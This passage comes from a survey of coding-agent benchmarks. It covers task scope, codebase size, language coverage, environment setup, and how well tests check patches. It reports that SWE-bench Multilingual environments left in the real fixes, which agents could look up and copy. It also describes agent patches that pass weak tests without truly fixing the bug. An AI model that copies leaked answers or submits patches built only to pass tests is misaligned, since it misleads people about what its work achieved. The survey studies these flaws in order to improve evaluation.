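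Zhang and colleagues found an even steeper drop. Their best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 48% of tasks whose gold patch changes fewer than five lines in a single file. It resolved less than 10% of tasks whose patch changes three or more files or over 100 lines, and none whose patch changes seven or more files. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to coordinate edits across files, but an independent chance of failure on each file would produce a similar pattern. An agent with a 48% chance of getting each file right would get three files right 11% of the time and seven files right 0.6% of the time.

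Newer models can sometimes complete changes that span many files. The tasks in *SWE-Bench ProMax* require changing an average of 261.6 lines across 11.4 files, and the best model resolves 41.2% of them. These tasks are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. They may be easier than bug fixes that span as many files, because an agent can often find every place to edit by searching for one name.

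### Codebase size with the task held fixed

Agents often score lower on larger codebases, but other things usually change along with size. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), agents translate whole projects. The average pass rate was 91.3% for projects under 10,000 lines, but the best agent scored 19.5% on the largest project, at 211,000 lines. Larger projects also have more code to translate, so the drop doesn't show that the same change gets harder as the code around it grows.

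Zhang and colleagues tested an agent on ordinary bug fixes. It often resolved more than 20% of tasks in repositories with fewer than 100 files and 20,000 lines, but rarely more than 5% in those with over 500 files. The larger projects may also have needed wider changes or had more complicated builds. In another comparison, the agent did better on the larger projects. It resolved 23.0% of new tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench, which average 223,000 lines, and 18.9% of tasks from the other projects, which average 68,000. The models may have been more familiar with the SWE-bench projects, and this may have outweighed the threefold difference in size.

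Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, come closer to isolating the effect of codebase size. They generated small programs and asked for changes to 25 functions, increasing the number of other functions from 5 to 200. Language models without tools, which had to read and rewrite the whole program, did worse as it grew. Agents stayed close to perfect because they could search for names and write scripts to analyse or edit the code. They also coped when the number of functions to edit rose from 5 to 200.

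These programs are tiny next to a production codebase, and the instructions explained the change with an example. The experiment shows that an agent can ignore irrelevant code with little effort when it knows what to search for. It is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with a vague report and 17 million lines to search.

The agents failed when the task required more understanding. Balepur and colleagues gave them two classes, which are bundles of related functions, and asked them to move the shared logic into a third class while preserving every difference between the two. Accuracy fell as the classes got longer, even though the edits stayed small. The agents relied too heavily on names and had trouble telling apart pieces of code that differed by a single line.

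The same researchers looked for this pattern in SWE-bench Verified. The number of times an agent read or analysed code correlated with success at −0.200, compared with −0.159 for the number of lines it edited. Both correlations are weak, corresponding to 4.0% and 2.5% of the variation in success. Reading may also be a symptom of failure, because a lost agent will read more.

A codebase can also slow agents down without causing them to fail. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares agents on the same tasks in cleaner and messier versions of the same code. The pass rate didn't change, but on the cleaner code agents read 7.1% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files they had already edited.

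Size may have a similar effect on cost, at least when the search tools are poor. Sourcegraph describes a task in Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, where an agent with ordinary local tools ran out of time after nearly two hours. With the company's own search tools, the agent finished in 89 seconds. That is one example, chosen by a company with a product to sell, and the average effect on success was much smaller. Jarmak tested the search tools on 370 tasks in repositories as large as Chromium, which has about 35 million lines. They raised the share of tasks in which at least one needed file turned up from 33% to 56%, but the average reward rose by only 0.035. If finding files were the main obstacle, such a large improvement in search should have helped more. (The initial tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use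 of the files.)

Field data also show little sign that size matters much. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied agents' pull requests in 392 public repositories. Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long pull requests took to be merged or closed. Codebase size and age together explained less than 1% of those differences beyond what popularity, language and activity explained. They mattered most for merge conflicts, which arise when separate changes to the code clash, but explained at most 11.5% of the differences there. These outcomes measure how projects handle agents' work, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the code was correct.

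The scope of the change and the quality of the clues therefore seem to explain more of agents' failures than codebase size does. Size could still matter a lot when the bug report is vague, because a larger codebase contains many more false matches for an agent to sort through. To test this directly, researchers could put the same bug in a small repository and a very large one, and in each case compare how agents do with a report that names the faulty function and one that doesn't.

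## Which languages and kinds of software do the benchmarks cover?

Every SWE-bench task is in Python, and most of the tasks come from a few projects. Brand and Denain found that Django supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. An agent that solved only the Django tasks would therefore score nearly 50%. Django and four other projects, which handle algebra, documentation, charts and machine learning, supply over 80% of the tasks. The five smallest contributors together supply about 8%.

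Many companies work mainly in other languages. Snowflake built its 65 tasks from changes that its own engineers had merged, and none is in a language that SWE-bench covers. 52 are in its Java services, eight are in a C++ engine, two span both languages and three are in Go. This mix is only a rough guide to what Snowflake's engineers write, because the company's largest search for tasks considered only changes to Java code. Some companies have their own languages. Meta, for example, writes much of its server code in Hack, which it developed from PHP. But SWE-bench is unusually close to the work of a team that builds websites with Django.

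### Why Python libraries came first

Besides having good tests, popular Python libraries install with a standard package manager and publish contributor guidelines, which often include the commands for building and testing the code. For *SWE-bench Multilingual*, Kabir Khandpur (2025) used such guidelines to set up projects in nine other languages, but discarded about 30% of the candidate projects because they wouldn't build locally or took too long to build or test.

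*SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Amazon, started with 377,300 pull requests from 49 projects in Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python. Similar filters left 2,110 tasks from 21 projects, or 0.6% of the pull requests, compared with 2.5% for SWE-bench.

### Benchmarks in more languages

Several benchmarks now apply SWE-bench's method to languages other than Python. One of the largest is *Multi-SWE-bench*, which began with 1,632 tasks in seven languages. The published version adds Python and has 2,132 tasks. The increase of 500 matches the size of SWE-bench Verified, so the Python tasks may well be that set.

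| Benchmark | Tasks | Projects | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | Python |
| Multi-SWE-bench, first version | 1,632 | 39 | Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C, C++ |
| SWE-PolyBench | 2,110 | 21 | JavaScript, TypeScript, Python, Java |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 42 | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby, Rust |
| SWE-bench-Live | 1,319 | 93 | Python at first, later seven or more |
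| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | 41 | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go |

A benchmark that covers many languages can still draw most of its tasks from a few languages or projects. JavaScript and TypeScript make up 83% of SWE-PolyBench. Rashid and colleagues note that an earlier Java benchmark, SWE-bench-java, has only 91 tasks, 85% of which concern Jackson, a family of data-handling libraries. In SWE-bench Multilingual, 11 of the 12 C++ tasks come from one text-formatting library, so the C++ score almost entirely measures performance on that library. Deng and colleagues limited this problem in SWE-bench Pro by allowing at most 100 tasks per project.

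The benchmarks include little C#, which many businesses use. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) mentions a C# benchmark, SWE-Sharp, but no benchmark in the table has C# among its main languages. *LoLBench* (2026), which tests large additions to big software systems, includes only two C# tasks.

### Has the gap between Python and other languages closed?

In 2025, Khandpur found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the SWE-agent scaffold, resolved 43% of SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 63% of SWE-bench Verified. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) used a different scaffold, OpenClaw, to run 11 newer models on the same 300 Multilingual tasks, plus 50 Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the two best of these models next to Khandpur's result.

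| Language | Tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43 | 58.1% | 88.4% | 93.0% |
| Java | 43 | 53.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| PHP | 43 | 48.8% | 76.7% | 74.4% |
| Ruby | 44 | 43.2% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 | 34.9% | 81.4% | 79.1% |
| Go | 42 | 31.0% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| C and C++ | 42 | 28.6% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| All of the above | 300 | 42.7% | 76.3% | 78.0% |
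| Python | 500 in 2025, 50 in 2026 | 63% | 82.0% | 78.0% |

The 20-point gap between Python and other languages in 2025 has shrunk to 6 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and to nothing for GPT-5.5. Across all 11 models, the average score is 68.4% in Python and 68.0% in the other languages. The Python sample has only 50 tasks, so chance alone can easily move a score by 10 points. A gap of several points could still exist, but one of 20 points looks unlikely.

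Evaluations that didn't correct a flaw in SWE-bench Multilingual may overestimate how well agents do outside Python, which would make the gap look smaller. Zheng and colleagues found that the benchmark's environments still contained each project's later history, including the real fixes, so an agent could look up the pull request number and copy the answer. The code that built the environments had removed this history for Python projects but not for the others. When Zheng and colleagues deleted it, as they did for their standard evaluations, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points and Kimi K2.6 lost 5.

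The differences among the other languages haven't shrunk in the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best and worst languages were 30 points apart, compared with 27 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 31 for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, *SWE-Trail* reported that a newly trained model, tested on the same 300 tasks, resolved 37.3% of those in Go and between 61% and 75% of those in each of the other eight languages.

### Is the language itself the problem?

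The order of languages by agent performance varies a great deal between benchmarks, which suggests that the differences aren't simply due to some languages being harder for agents. All 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested did worst in Go, but Deng and colleagues found that most models did better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript on SWE-bench Pro. Java is near the top on SWE-bench Multilingual but last on LoLBench. On LoLBench, 28 agents passed an average of 48.5% of the fail-to-pass tests in C and C++, 46.3% in Rust, 31.7% in Python, 21.7% in TypeScript, 13.5% in Go and 6.0% in Java.

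The 11 models may agree about Go only because they all attempted the same 42 tasks, which could happen to be hard. A third of those tasks come from one project, the Caddy web server. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only two of Caddy's 14 tasks but 11 of the other 28. Without Caddy, its Go score rises from 31% to 39%, close to its 43% on the whole benchmark.

Task difficulty differs between languages in some benchmarks. In SWE-PolyBench, the average Java solution changes 3.6 files, compared with 2.0 for Python. It also changes 9.8 functions and classes, compared with 5.8 for Python and 2.6 for JavaScript. These wider changes alone could explain a low Java score on this benchmark. But size doesn't explain every difference in scores, since Khandpur found that Rust had the highest resolve rate even though its solutions were longer than average.

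Another possible cause is that models have seen less code in some languages. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) suggests this is why models did better in Python and Java than in Go and C++. This explanation fits poorly with SWE-bench Multilingual, where models do best in Rust even though far less public code exists in Rust than in JavaScript. SWE-Trail offers some further evidence against it. Only three of the 300 issues used to collect its training data were in C, but performance improved more in C than in any other language. The gain was at most 12 percentage points on 30 tasks, fewer than four extra tasks per run, so it could be partly luck. Still, it suggests that skills learned in one language carry over to others.

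Lack of exposure probably matters more for very rare languages. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) compares six agents on mainstream benchmarks and on four esoteric languages, which hardly anyone uses for real work. The agents' scores were much further apart on the esoteric languages. Two agents with similar SWE-bench scores may therefore perform differently on code written in a company's in-house language.

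The tools around the model can also favour one language. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that existing agents often relied on Python-specific tools. For example, several early scaffolds located functions with software that could only read Python. Compiled languages can also be harder to work in because one mistake may stop the whole program from building, and then no test can run.

On LoLBench, the scaffold made a large difference to scores even within one language. Claude Opus 5 resolved 32% of the Python tasks with Claude Code but 8% with another scaffold, OpenCode. The ranking of scaffolds also changed from language to language, so a team may be able to fix a low score in one language by switching scaffolds.

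To separate these causes, researchers need to change one thing at a time. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) gives agents the same programming-contest problems in different languages, so differences between languages can't be due to harder tasks. It finds that agents don't necessarily use the most tokens in the language with the longest programs. But contest problems involve no large codebase and little build work, so this design can't measure the effect of a complicated build.

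Multi-SWE-bench includes human difficulty ratings, so researchers could compare scores on tasks that experts considered equally hard in different languages. This would reduce the effect of uneven task selection, but it wouldn't separate a lack of training data from poor tools. To do that, researchers could keep the model and tasks fixed and change only the tools, for example by giving the agent a single command that builds and tests the code. If scores in a low-scoring language then rose to match the others, tooling would be the likely cause of the gap. The evidence so far suggests that task selection explains much of the difference between common languages, but it is still unclear how much training data and tooling each contribute.

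### Libraries and applications

Most of the projects in SWE-bench are tools for programmers or libraries, which are code that other programs use, such as a package for drawing charts. These are easier to test than applications, which people use directly, such as an online shop, because a test can often call one function and check what it returns. Testing an application may require a database, a browser or a connection to another company's service.

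The newer benchmarks cover a wider range of software. SWE-bench Multilingual includes the database Redis and the monitoring system Prometheus. Amazon Web Services describes SWE-PolyBench as ranging from web frameworks to code editors and machine-learning tools. SWE-bench Pro comes closest to ordinary company software, with consumer apps, business platforms and developer tools.

One of its tasks comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every book. The site fills in missing details about books from Amazon and another database, and the agent has to add Google Books as a fallback. The new code must look up a book by its number, convert the result into Open Library's format and queue it for import. It should use Google only when the Amazon lookup finds nothing and the request has two particular settings switched on. If Google returns several matches,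 the code must record a warning and import none of them. Each step is simple, but the agent has to fit them into an existing system with rules it couldn't guess from general knowledge of Python.

Deng and colleagues found that resolve rates varied widely between projects in SWE-bench Pro. On some projects, every model resolved less than 10% of the tasks, while on others certain models resolved more than half. They suggest that code complexity, documentation quality and the type of problem all contribute. They did not test whether applications as a group are harder than libraries.

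User interfaces are harder to cover because their bugs are often visible only on a screen. SWE-bench Multimodal has 510 tasks whose issues include images or other visual material, taken from projects written mostly in JavaScript and TypeScript. Other benchmarks may exclude such bugs when selecting tasks. Khandpur, for instance, left out every issue that relied on a link to a live example on a site such as StackBlitz, which is how web developers often report bugs, because many agents couldn't open the link.

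Embedded software, which runs inside devices such as sensors and car parts, is almost absent. The closest match in SWE-bench Multilingual is a set of five tasks from MicroPython, a version of Python for small chips, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them. These tasks run on an ordinary computer, so they don't test whether an agent would notice a fault that appears only on the real device.

Services are hard to include even for a company that owns the code. Snowflake rejected some changes because its test environment couldn't start the service involved. In 39 of the tasks it kept, the tests start their own database.

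### Scientific code

*AInsteinBench* (2025) tests agents on 244 tasks from six scientific codebases, which combine Python with faster languages such as C++ and Fortran. In some tasks the agent fixes a real bug, and in others it rebuilds a part of the code that the researchers removed. Experts checked that each task involved real science and rated its difficulty.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 44.0% of the tasks overall. It solved 67.6% in quantum computing, 53.7% in molecular simulation, 38.3% in quantum chemistry and 19.6% in cheminformatics, which uses software to analyse molecules. The 48-point gap between the best and worst fields is larger than the 29-point gap between tasks that experts rated easy and hard. Each field has only about 50 tasks on average, but the gap between fields is too large to be mostly chance.

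Many of the cheminformatics tasks require reasoning about the three-dimensional shape of a molecule, which the models did poorly. Other failures came from small mathematical errors. In one gravity simulation, the model got nearly everything right but mishandled a limit and left out an absolute value. Changing two lines made the results accurate. In another case, a proposed fix failed to keep the number of electrons constant. An experienced programmer without the scientific background could make the same mistakes, so a high score on web framework tasks is weak evidence that an agent can write scientific software.

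AInsteinBench also leaves out much of what scientific programmers do. Its tasks must run reliably on a few ordinary processors, which rules out long simulations, jobs spread across many machines and code that depends heavily on graphics chips. A laboratory that runs week-long simulations on a supercomputer would therefore have to test agents on that work itself. Projects with few tests are also underrepresented, even when their science is just as important.

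## What work disappears when the environment is already set up?

Much of the software that benchmarks leave out is hard to run on an ordinary computer. Other software also needs some setup before its tests will run, and in most benchmarks the makers do this before the agent starts.

### What a container image supplies

A container is an isolated workspace on a computer, with its own files and installed programs. A container image is a saved copy that can be used to start any number of identical containers. For a coding benchmark, the image normally holds the operating system's packages, the right version of the programming language, the packages the project uses, build tools such as compilers, and the project itself. The benchmark's makers also work out a command that runs the tests.

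*SWE-rebench* (2025) has a language model write the installation recipe for each project. One example project allows Python 3.6 or later and version 3.0.0 or later of the code checker flake8. The model picked Python 3.9 as a safe middle choice, found the install command in the documentation and chose `pytest tests/test_bugbear.py` to run the tests. Because the project accepts many versions of flake8, someone who installs it a year later may get a different one, and a test may then fail even though the project's code hasn't changed. An image avoids this by pinning the exact versions that worked.

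SWE-bench discards tasks that fail to install or run. For SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues had professional engineers build the environments by hand, adding packages and tools until each project and its tests ran. They then ran the tests several times on the reference solutions and dropped any problem whose tests didn't pass consistently.

Automatic methods lose many more projects. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) describes a system that recovered working historical environments for only 20% to 30% of repositories. *You Name It, I Run It* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2024) reports an extreme case, GitBug-Java, a collection of Java bugs whose makers started with 66,042 repositories and got the tests running in 228. In *RepoClean* (2026), an agent first inspects each repository and excludes those where it judges automatic setup infeasible. Benchmarks with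 prebuilt environments therefore spare the tested agent some setup work and also tend to exclude the projects where that work is hardest.

### What production code adds

A company's code may need several things that a public Python library usually doesn't:

- Private package registries. The company's own libraries come from an internal server, which the agent needs permission to reach.
- Conflicting versions. Two parts of a system may need different versions of the same package.
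- Generated code. Some source files don't exist until a tool creates them, for example from a description of the messages that two services exchange. Until then, the code appears to call functions that nobody wrote.
- Credentials. A test may need a password or key, which a company may not want to give an agent.
- Databases and other services. The agent may have to start a database, create its tables and load sample data before one test can run.
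- Remote builds. Large monorepos often compile and test code on a shared cluster of machines, so a test can fail because the cluster had a problem.

Studies of environment setup can miss some of these too. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu et al., 2026) collected 1,019 records of failed setups but excluded 115 from its analysis because the cause was external, such as a network failure, a missing credential or a full disk. Excluding them makes sense in a study of agents' mistakes, but at a company a missing credential may be the main thing that stops the work.

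### Direct and transitive dependencies

A direct dependency is a package that the project itself requires. A transitive dependency is a package that one of those packages requires. Suppose an online shop uses one package for payments and another for reports. Both need the same date-handling package, but payments requires version 1 and reports requires version 2. A Python environment normally holds only one version of a package, so the two can't work together. The shop's programmers never chose the date package, but they have to find releases of the payments and reports packages that work with the same version of it.

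The number of package pairs that could conflict grows much faster than the number of packages. Twenty packages form 190 pairs, and 200 form 19,900.

Many projects keep a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency. This helps only if the recorded versions still install. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to set up FHEMPY, a home-automation project, and hit a conflict among the locked versions. The agent retried similar commands, then switched to a different installer, which brought in other versions and caused a series of new errors.

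The size of the difference in dependency counts between benchmark projects and company code is unknown, because benchmark papers usually report files, lines and tests instead, and companies rarely publish the lock files that would make the comparison easy. The closest measurement comes from Li and colleagues, who found that agents used an average of 18 to 42 commands to install a project's dependencies, depending on the benchmark, more than for any other stage of setup. Dependencies and test tools together accounted for 65% to 94% of the repairs made within a stage. These figures don't measure how many packages a project has, since one command can install hundreds.

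### Can agents do the setup themselves?

Several benchmarks test this directly. They differ a lot in what they count as success.

*Beyond pip install* (Milliken, Kang and Yoo, 2024) tested whether an agent called Installamatic could set up 40 Python projects. Bouzenia and Pradel tested ExecutionAgent on 50 projects in 14 languages. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) used 994 projects and checked the results without running any tests. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) started agents in a bare Linux system and included tasks with databases and background services. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that can look up 667 lessons from earlier setups.

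| Benchmark | Size | What counts as success | Best result in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installamatic's | 40 Python projects | At least one test passes | 21 of 40, in at least one of ten tries |
| ExecutionAgent's | 50 projects, 14 languages | The test suite runs | 33 of 50 |
| EnvBench, Python | 329 projects | No imported package is missing | 6.7% |
| EnvBench, Java and Kotlin | 665 projects | The code compiles | 29.5% |
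| SetupBench, repository tasks | 54 tasks, seven languages | A prepared check succeeds | 57.4% |
| SetupBench, database tasks | Part of 93 tasks in all | A prepared check succeeds | 53.3% |
| EnvPilot's AES-Bench | 112 tasks, nine languages | The test suite runs | 75.0% |

The GPT-4o agent's low EnvBench scores partly reflect the choice of projects. Eliseeva and colleagues wrote simple scripts that install whatever a project's configuration files list, and removed the 62 Python projects and 309 Java and Kotlin projects that the scripts could set up. If the benchmark included those projects and the agent succeeded on all of them, its scores would rise to 21% in Python and 52% in Java and Kotlin.

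The Python check is also unreliable. It looks for code that imports a package that isn't installed, but it can't follow every way of loading a package, and some projects refer to obsolete packages. When two experienced programmers wrote setup scripts for 30 of the projects, only 20 passed. The best automatic methods passed three. The check can also be too lenient. Zhou and colleagues found that 90% of the setups from EnvBench's own tool passed it, but only 38% passed when another agent tested whether the packages would load.

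EnvBench leaves out monorepos because they are harder to set up and grade. It also leaves out projects that contain Docker files, which removed 47% of the remaining Python projects and 34% of the remaining Java and Kotlin projects. Since companies often use Docker to package their services, this rule probably removed many of the projects most like company codebases.

### Progress since 2025

Li and colleagues tested a newer agent, HerAgent, on three of these benchmarks and on 420 Python projects from another benchmark, Repo2Run. HerAgent divides the setup into blocks, such as installing system packages or choosing a language version. It checks each block and saves a snapshot of the container before moving on. The table shows its results with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, over three attempts at each task.

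| Benchmark | Average attempt | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installamatic's | 80% | 93% | 55% |
| ExecutionAgent's | 67% | 80% | 46% |
| SetupBench, repository tasks | 73% | 91% | 46% |
| Repo2Run's | 82% | 94% | 61% |

Li and colleagues report the middle column of results as the success rate. That number suits a team that wants to build an image once and reuse it, as long as the team can tell which attempt worked. The other two columns are more relevant to a team whose agent starts from a bare machine for every task. On SetupBench, HerAgent succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks.

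The scaffold matters a great deal here. Zhou and colleagues ran several on 100 of EnvBench's Python projects, all with the same model, Qwen 3.5 Plus. Claude Code set up 73% of the projects and their own scaffold, SetupX, set up 92%. SetupX can look up fixes from earlier projects, and without that memory it managed 82%. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6, which costs more than ten times as much, left the score at 92%. (The judges were also language models, running a procedure that Zhou and colleagues designed.)

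SetupX did much less well when several repositories had to work together, such as a client and a server. It fully set up 6 of 22 such combinations, while another scaffold, Qwen Code, fully set up one. Each got at least most of the way in 17. Qwen Code often confirmed that the tests could be found, then stopped without running them. The 6 of 22 isn't directly comparable with the 92% for single projects because the grading differs. But connected services are common in companies, and these combinations come closer to that situation than the other tests do.

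### Why setups fail

Documentation is a common cause of setup failures. Milliken and colleagues needed 31 different combinations of installation and testing steps for their 40 projects, and the most common reason for failure was a step that the documentation didn't mention. Agents can also follow the wrong instructions. For FastAPI, a web framework, Installamatic used the instructions for people building with FastAPI, which don't cover installing the tools for testing FastAPI itself.

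ExecutionAgent ran the tests of all ten Java projects but did worst on C and C++ projects, which are built in less standard ways. It also succeeded on only two of the nine projects that contain other repositories.

Some setups work only until the session ends. Arora and colleagues saw agents make changes that didn't persist, so a person who opened the environment afterwards couldn't use them. Li and colleagues found that HerAgent's success rate on SetupBench fell from 91% to 26% when it fixed problems in the running container but didn't copy the fixes into its saved script, because the script no longer worked in a fresh container.

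Many setup benchmarks record only the final result, so they don't show which step went wrong. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assesses the intermediate steps instead, which is useful because an error may appear long after the mistake that caused it.

Some errors do point straight to their cause. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a Rust build fails because the file `libgcc_s.so.1` is missing, and installing the package `libgcc` fixes it. Li and colleagues describe a harder case in DataHub, a project with Java services, Python tools and a website:

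1. The agent's first three commands install system packages and the basic language tools.
2. Command 7 installs version 17 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The installation succeeds.
3. Commands 11 and 12 install the packages for the website.
4. Command 14 checks whether the website starts, and it fails.

The cause is the choice of Node version at command 7. Node 17 comes with version 3 of OpenSSL, a cryptography library, which no longer supports an old method of computing hashes (short fingerprints of data). The website's version of Webpack, which bundles code for the browser, still uses that method. Undoing only the last command would leave the wrong version of Node in place. In this example, fixing the problem one command at a time took another 12 commands of cleanup and retries. HerAgent would go back to the snapshot from before it set up Node, choose a different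 version and repeat the later steps. An agent given a prebuilt image would avoid the problem, because someone else would already have found a version of Node that works.

### Why a monorepo can't return to last year

SWE-bench can go back years to the code before a fix because a small public project can usually run on one machine with old versions of public packages. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this often doesn't work for Meta's monorepo.

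Recreating an old environment at Meta takes more than retrieving the old code. Code search and navigation run as separate services that continually index the latest code and can't roll back to match an old version. An agent working on last year's code could search for a function and get a file that didn't exist then. Command-line tools and compilers expire after 30 to 365 days. The build system and the programs that check code for type errors often rely on precomputed indexes of the whole repository, which expire within days or weeks. Rebuilding an index for old code may fail because today's tools no longer support that code. Meta also deletes test logs after a short time, and its rules may forbid running outdated code near live services.

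To fix this, Meta would have to preserve old copies of its search, build and testing services along with the container image, because much of what the agent needs is outside the container.

For each task in their benchmark, Harvest, Jha and colleagues instead undo a single change in the current codebase. They choose a change that a developer made with an AI assistant and that Meta later merged, and they give the agent the developer's original request. They drop the task if later edits overlap with the change and prevent them from undoing it cleanly.

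They then look for tests that pass on the current code and fail once the change is reversed. They run each candidate test three times on the reversed code and ignore the first two results, since early runs often fail only because the build system hasn't finished preparing a workspace. They keep a test if the third run fails and its log shows no known infrastructure problem.

As developers keep editing the code, more old changes become impossible to reverse, so Jha and colleagues regularly rebuild the benchmark from recent work. This keeps the tasks current and lets agents use the same tools as Meta's developers. However, scores from March and September would come from different tasks, so a fair comparison of two agents requires running both on the same edition. The method probably also favours rarely edited parts of the codebase, because changes to frequently edited files are the first to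 conflict with later edits.

### The case for prebuilt environments

If every agent had to build its own environment, a failed test could mean either a bad patch or a bad setup. A bad setup can also hide failures. ExecutionAgent ran only 2,392 of the 3,269 tests in Activiti, a Java project, because one module didn't compile and the remaining tests never started. A patch that broke something covered by the other 877 tests could still have passed. Giving every agent the same tested image removes most of this uncertainty, so differences between scores are more likely to come from the agents.

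Prebuilt environments are also fairly realistic. Companies often give new developers a prepared laptop, a setup script or an image, along with colleagues who can help when it doesn't work. Setup is also mostly done once per repository. If an engineer spends eight hours building an image that an agent uses for 200 tasks, that comes to 2.4 minutes per task. Agents can do some of this work too. HerAgent's attempts on SetupBench took an average of 21 minutes and cost about 30 cents.

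The missing setup work is a weak reason for a team to distrust a benchmark score if it already has a working image. The omission matters more if the team's code doesn't build on a clean machine, because an agent can still write a patch there but can't test it. Researchers could measure the effect by giving the same agent the same tasks in a bare container and in a prepared one.

Even with a good image, some tasks involve changing the environment itself, such as upgrading Python, replacing an abandoned package or adding a database. A benchmark with a fixed image and no network access can include few of these tasks, so its score is weak evidence of how well an agent would handle them.

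## How well do the tests check the work?

A passing test shows only that the code does what that test checks. A repository's test coverage is the share of its lines of code that run at least once when all its tests run. High coverage makes an agent more likely to notice when it breaks something. But the tests that grade any one task are a much smaller set, and they can be poor even if the repository has 95% coverage. Coverage also doesn't measure whether tests check results. A test that calls a tax function without checking the answer covers that function as fully as one that compares the answer with the correct amount.

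### How much testing do benchmarks and companies have?

Coverage figures for directly comparing benchmark projects with company code are scarce, but the amount of test code is a rough substitute. Snowflake's monorepo has 43 million lines, 17 million of them outside the tests. If most of the rest is tests, Snowflake has about 1.5 lines of tests per line of other code. The median project in BOBA-Bench has 97 lines of tests and 424 lines of code, or roughly a quarter of a line of tests per line of code. So company code isn't always less tested than public code, although a company that publishes its own benchmark is probably more careful than most.

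Many changes come without tests, even in public projects. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 23% of commits made by coding agents add or modify tests, compared with 13% of other commits. A pull request can contain several commits, so it is more likely to include a test. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which 40% to 43% of pull requests included tests, with little difference between those written with and without an agent's help. At that rate, a benchmark that requires tests discards more than half of all pull requests by that rule alone.

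Snowflake's filtering shows how selective this can be. In one month, its engineers merged 13,965 changes to the part of the code the company was searching. Only 4,218 (30%) changed Java source code and added a test of new behaviour. Some of the others may have had tests but changed no Java. A language model then scored the 4,218 changes, and AI agents inspected 384 of the highest-ranked, of which 84 (22%) passed. The pass rate among all 4,218 would probably have been lower, since the agents saw the most promising ones. Snowflake explains that many changes repeat a mechanical edit across the code or have tests that check the code's structure instead of its behaviour. The model also rejected changes whose tests demanded exact wording.

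Benchmarks also differ in how many tests grade each task. Cuadron and Gupta counted them for three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Median fail-to-pass tests | Median pass-to-pass tests | Tasks with any pass-to-pass tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 50 | 97.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 3 | 0 | 49.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public Python tasks | 4 | 12 | 77.8% |
| BOBA-Bench, single requests | 2 | 45 | 96.0% |

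About half of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so an agent could break an existing feature in one of them and still get full credit. Snowflake's tasks average 10 fail-to-pass and 44 pass-to-pass tests. Snowflake requires at least 10 pass-to-pass tests for a new task and adds existing ones if the pull request has too few.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

In one SWE-bench Verified task, the algebra package SymPy wrongly rejected some points with real coordinates when automatic evaluation was off, with an error saying the coordinates were imaginary. An agent fixed this by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. That removed the error, but it also meant SymPy would accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The patch passed because none of the grading tests included such a point.

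*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) measured how common such mistakes are, using 877 passing patches from three agents that had each resolved 53% to 62% of SWE-bench Verified. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, instead of only the test files that the original pull request had changed, 68 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the gold patch passes.

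Some mistakes escape every existing test, so they also built a tool called PatchDiff, which looks for differences between an agent's patch and the gold patch:

1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed.
2. It shows a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that one patch passes and the other fails.
3. It runs each such test 20 times on each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

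PatchDiff found a difference in 29.6% of the patches, but a patch can differ and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't judge the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour. From the 22 wrong patches, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' resolve rates by about 6 percentage points. If the 51 uncertain patches were also wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

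In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. They ran each test on the gold patch and on agents' passing patches, and two of them reviewed any case where the results differed. One task is to make seaborn, a charting library, handle missing data when it fits a curve. The original test removed the x and y values from the same rows. One agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when only the x value was missing.

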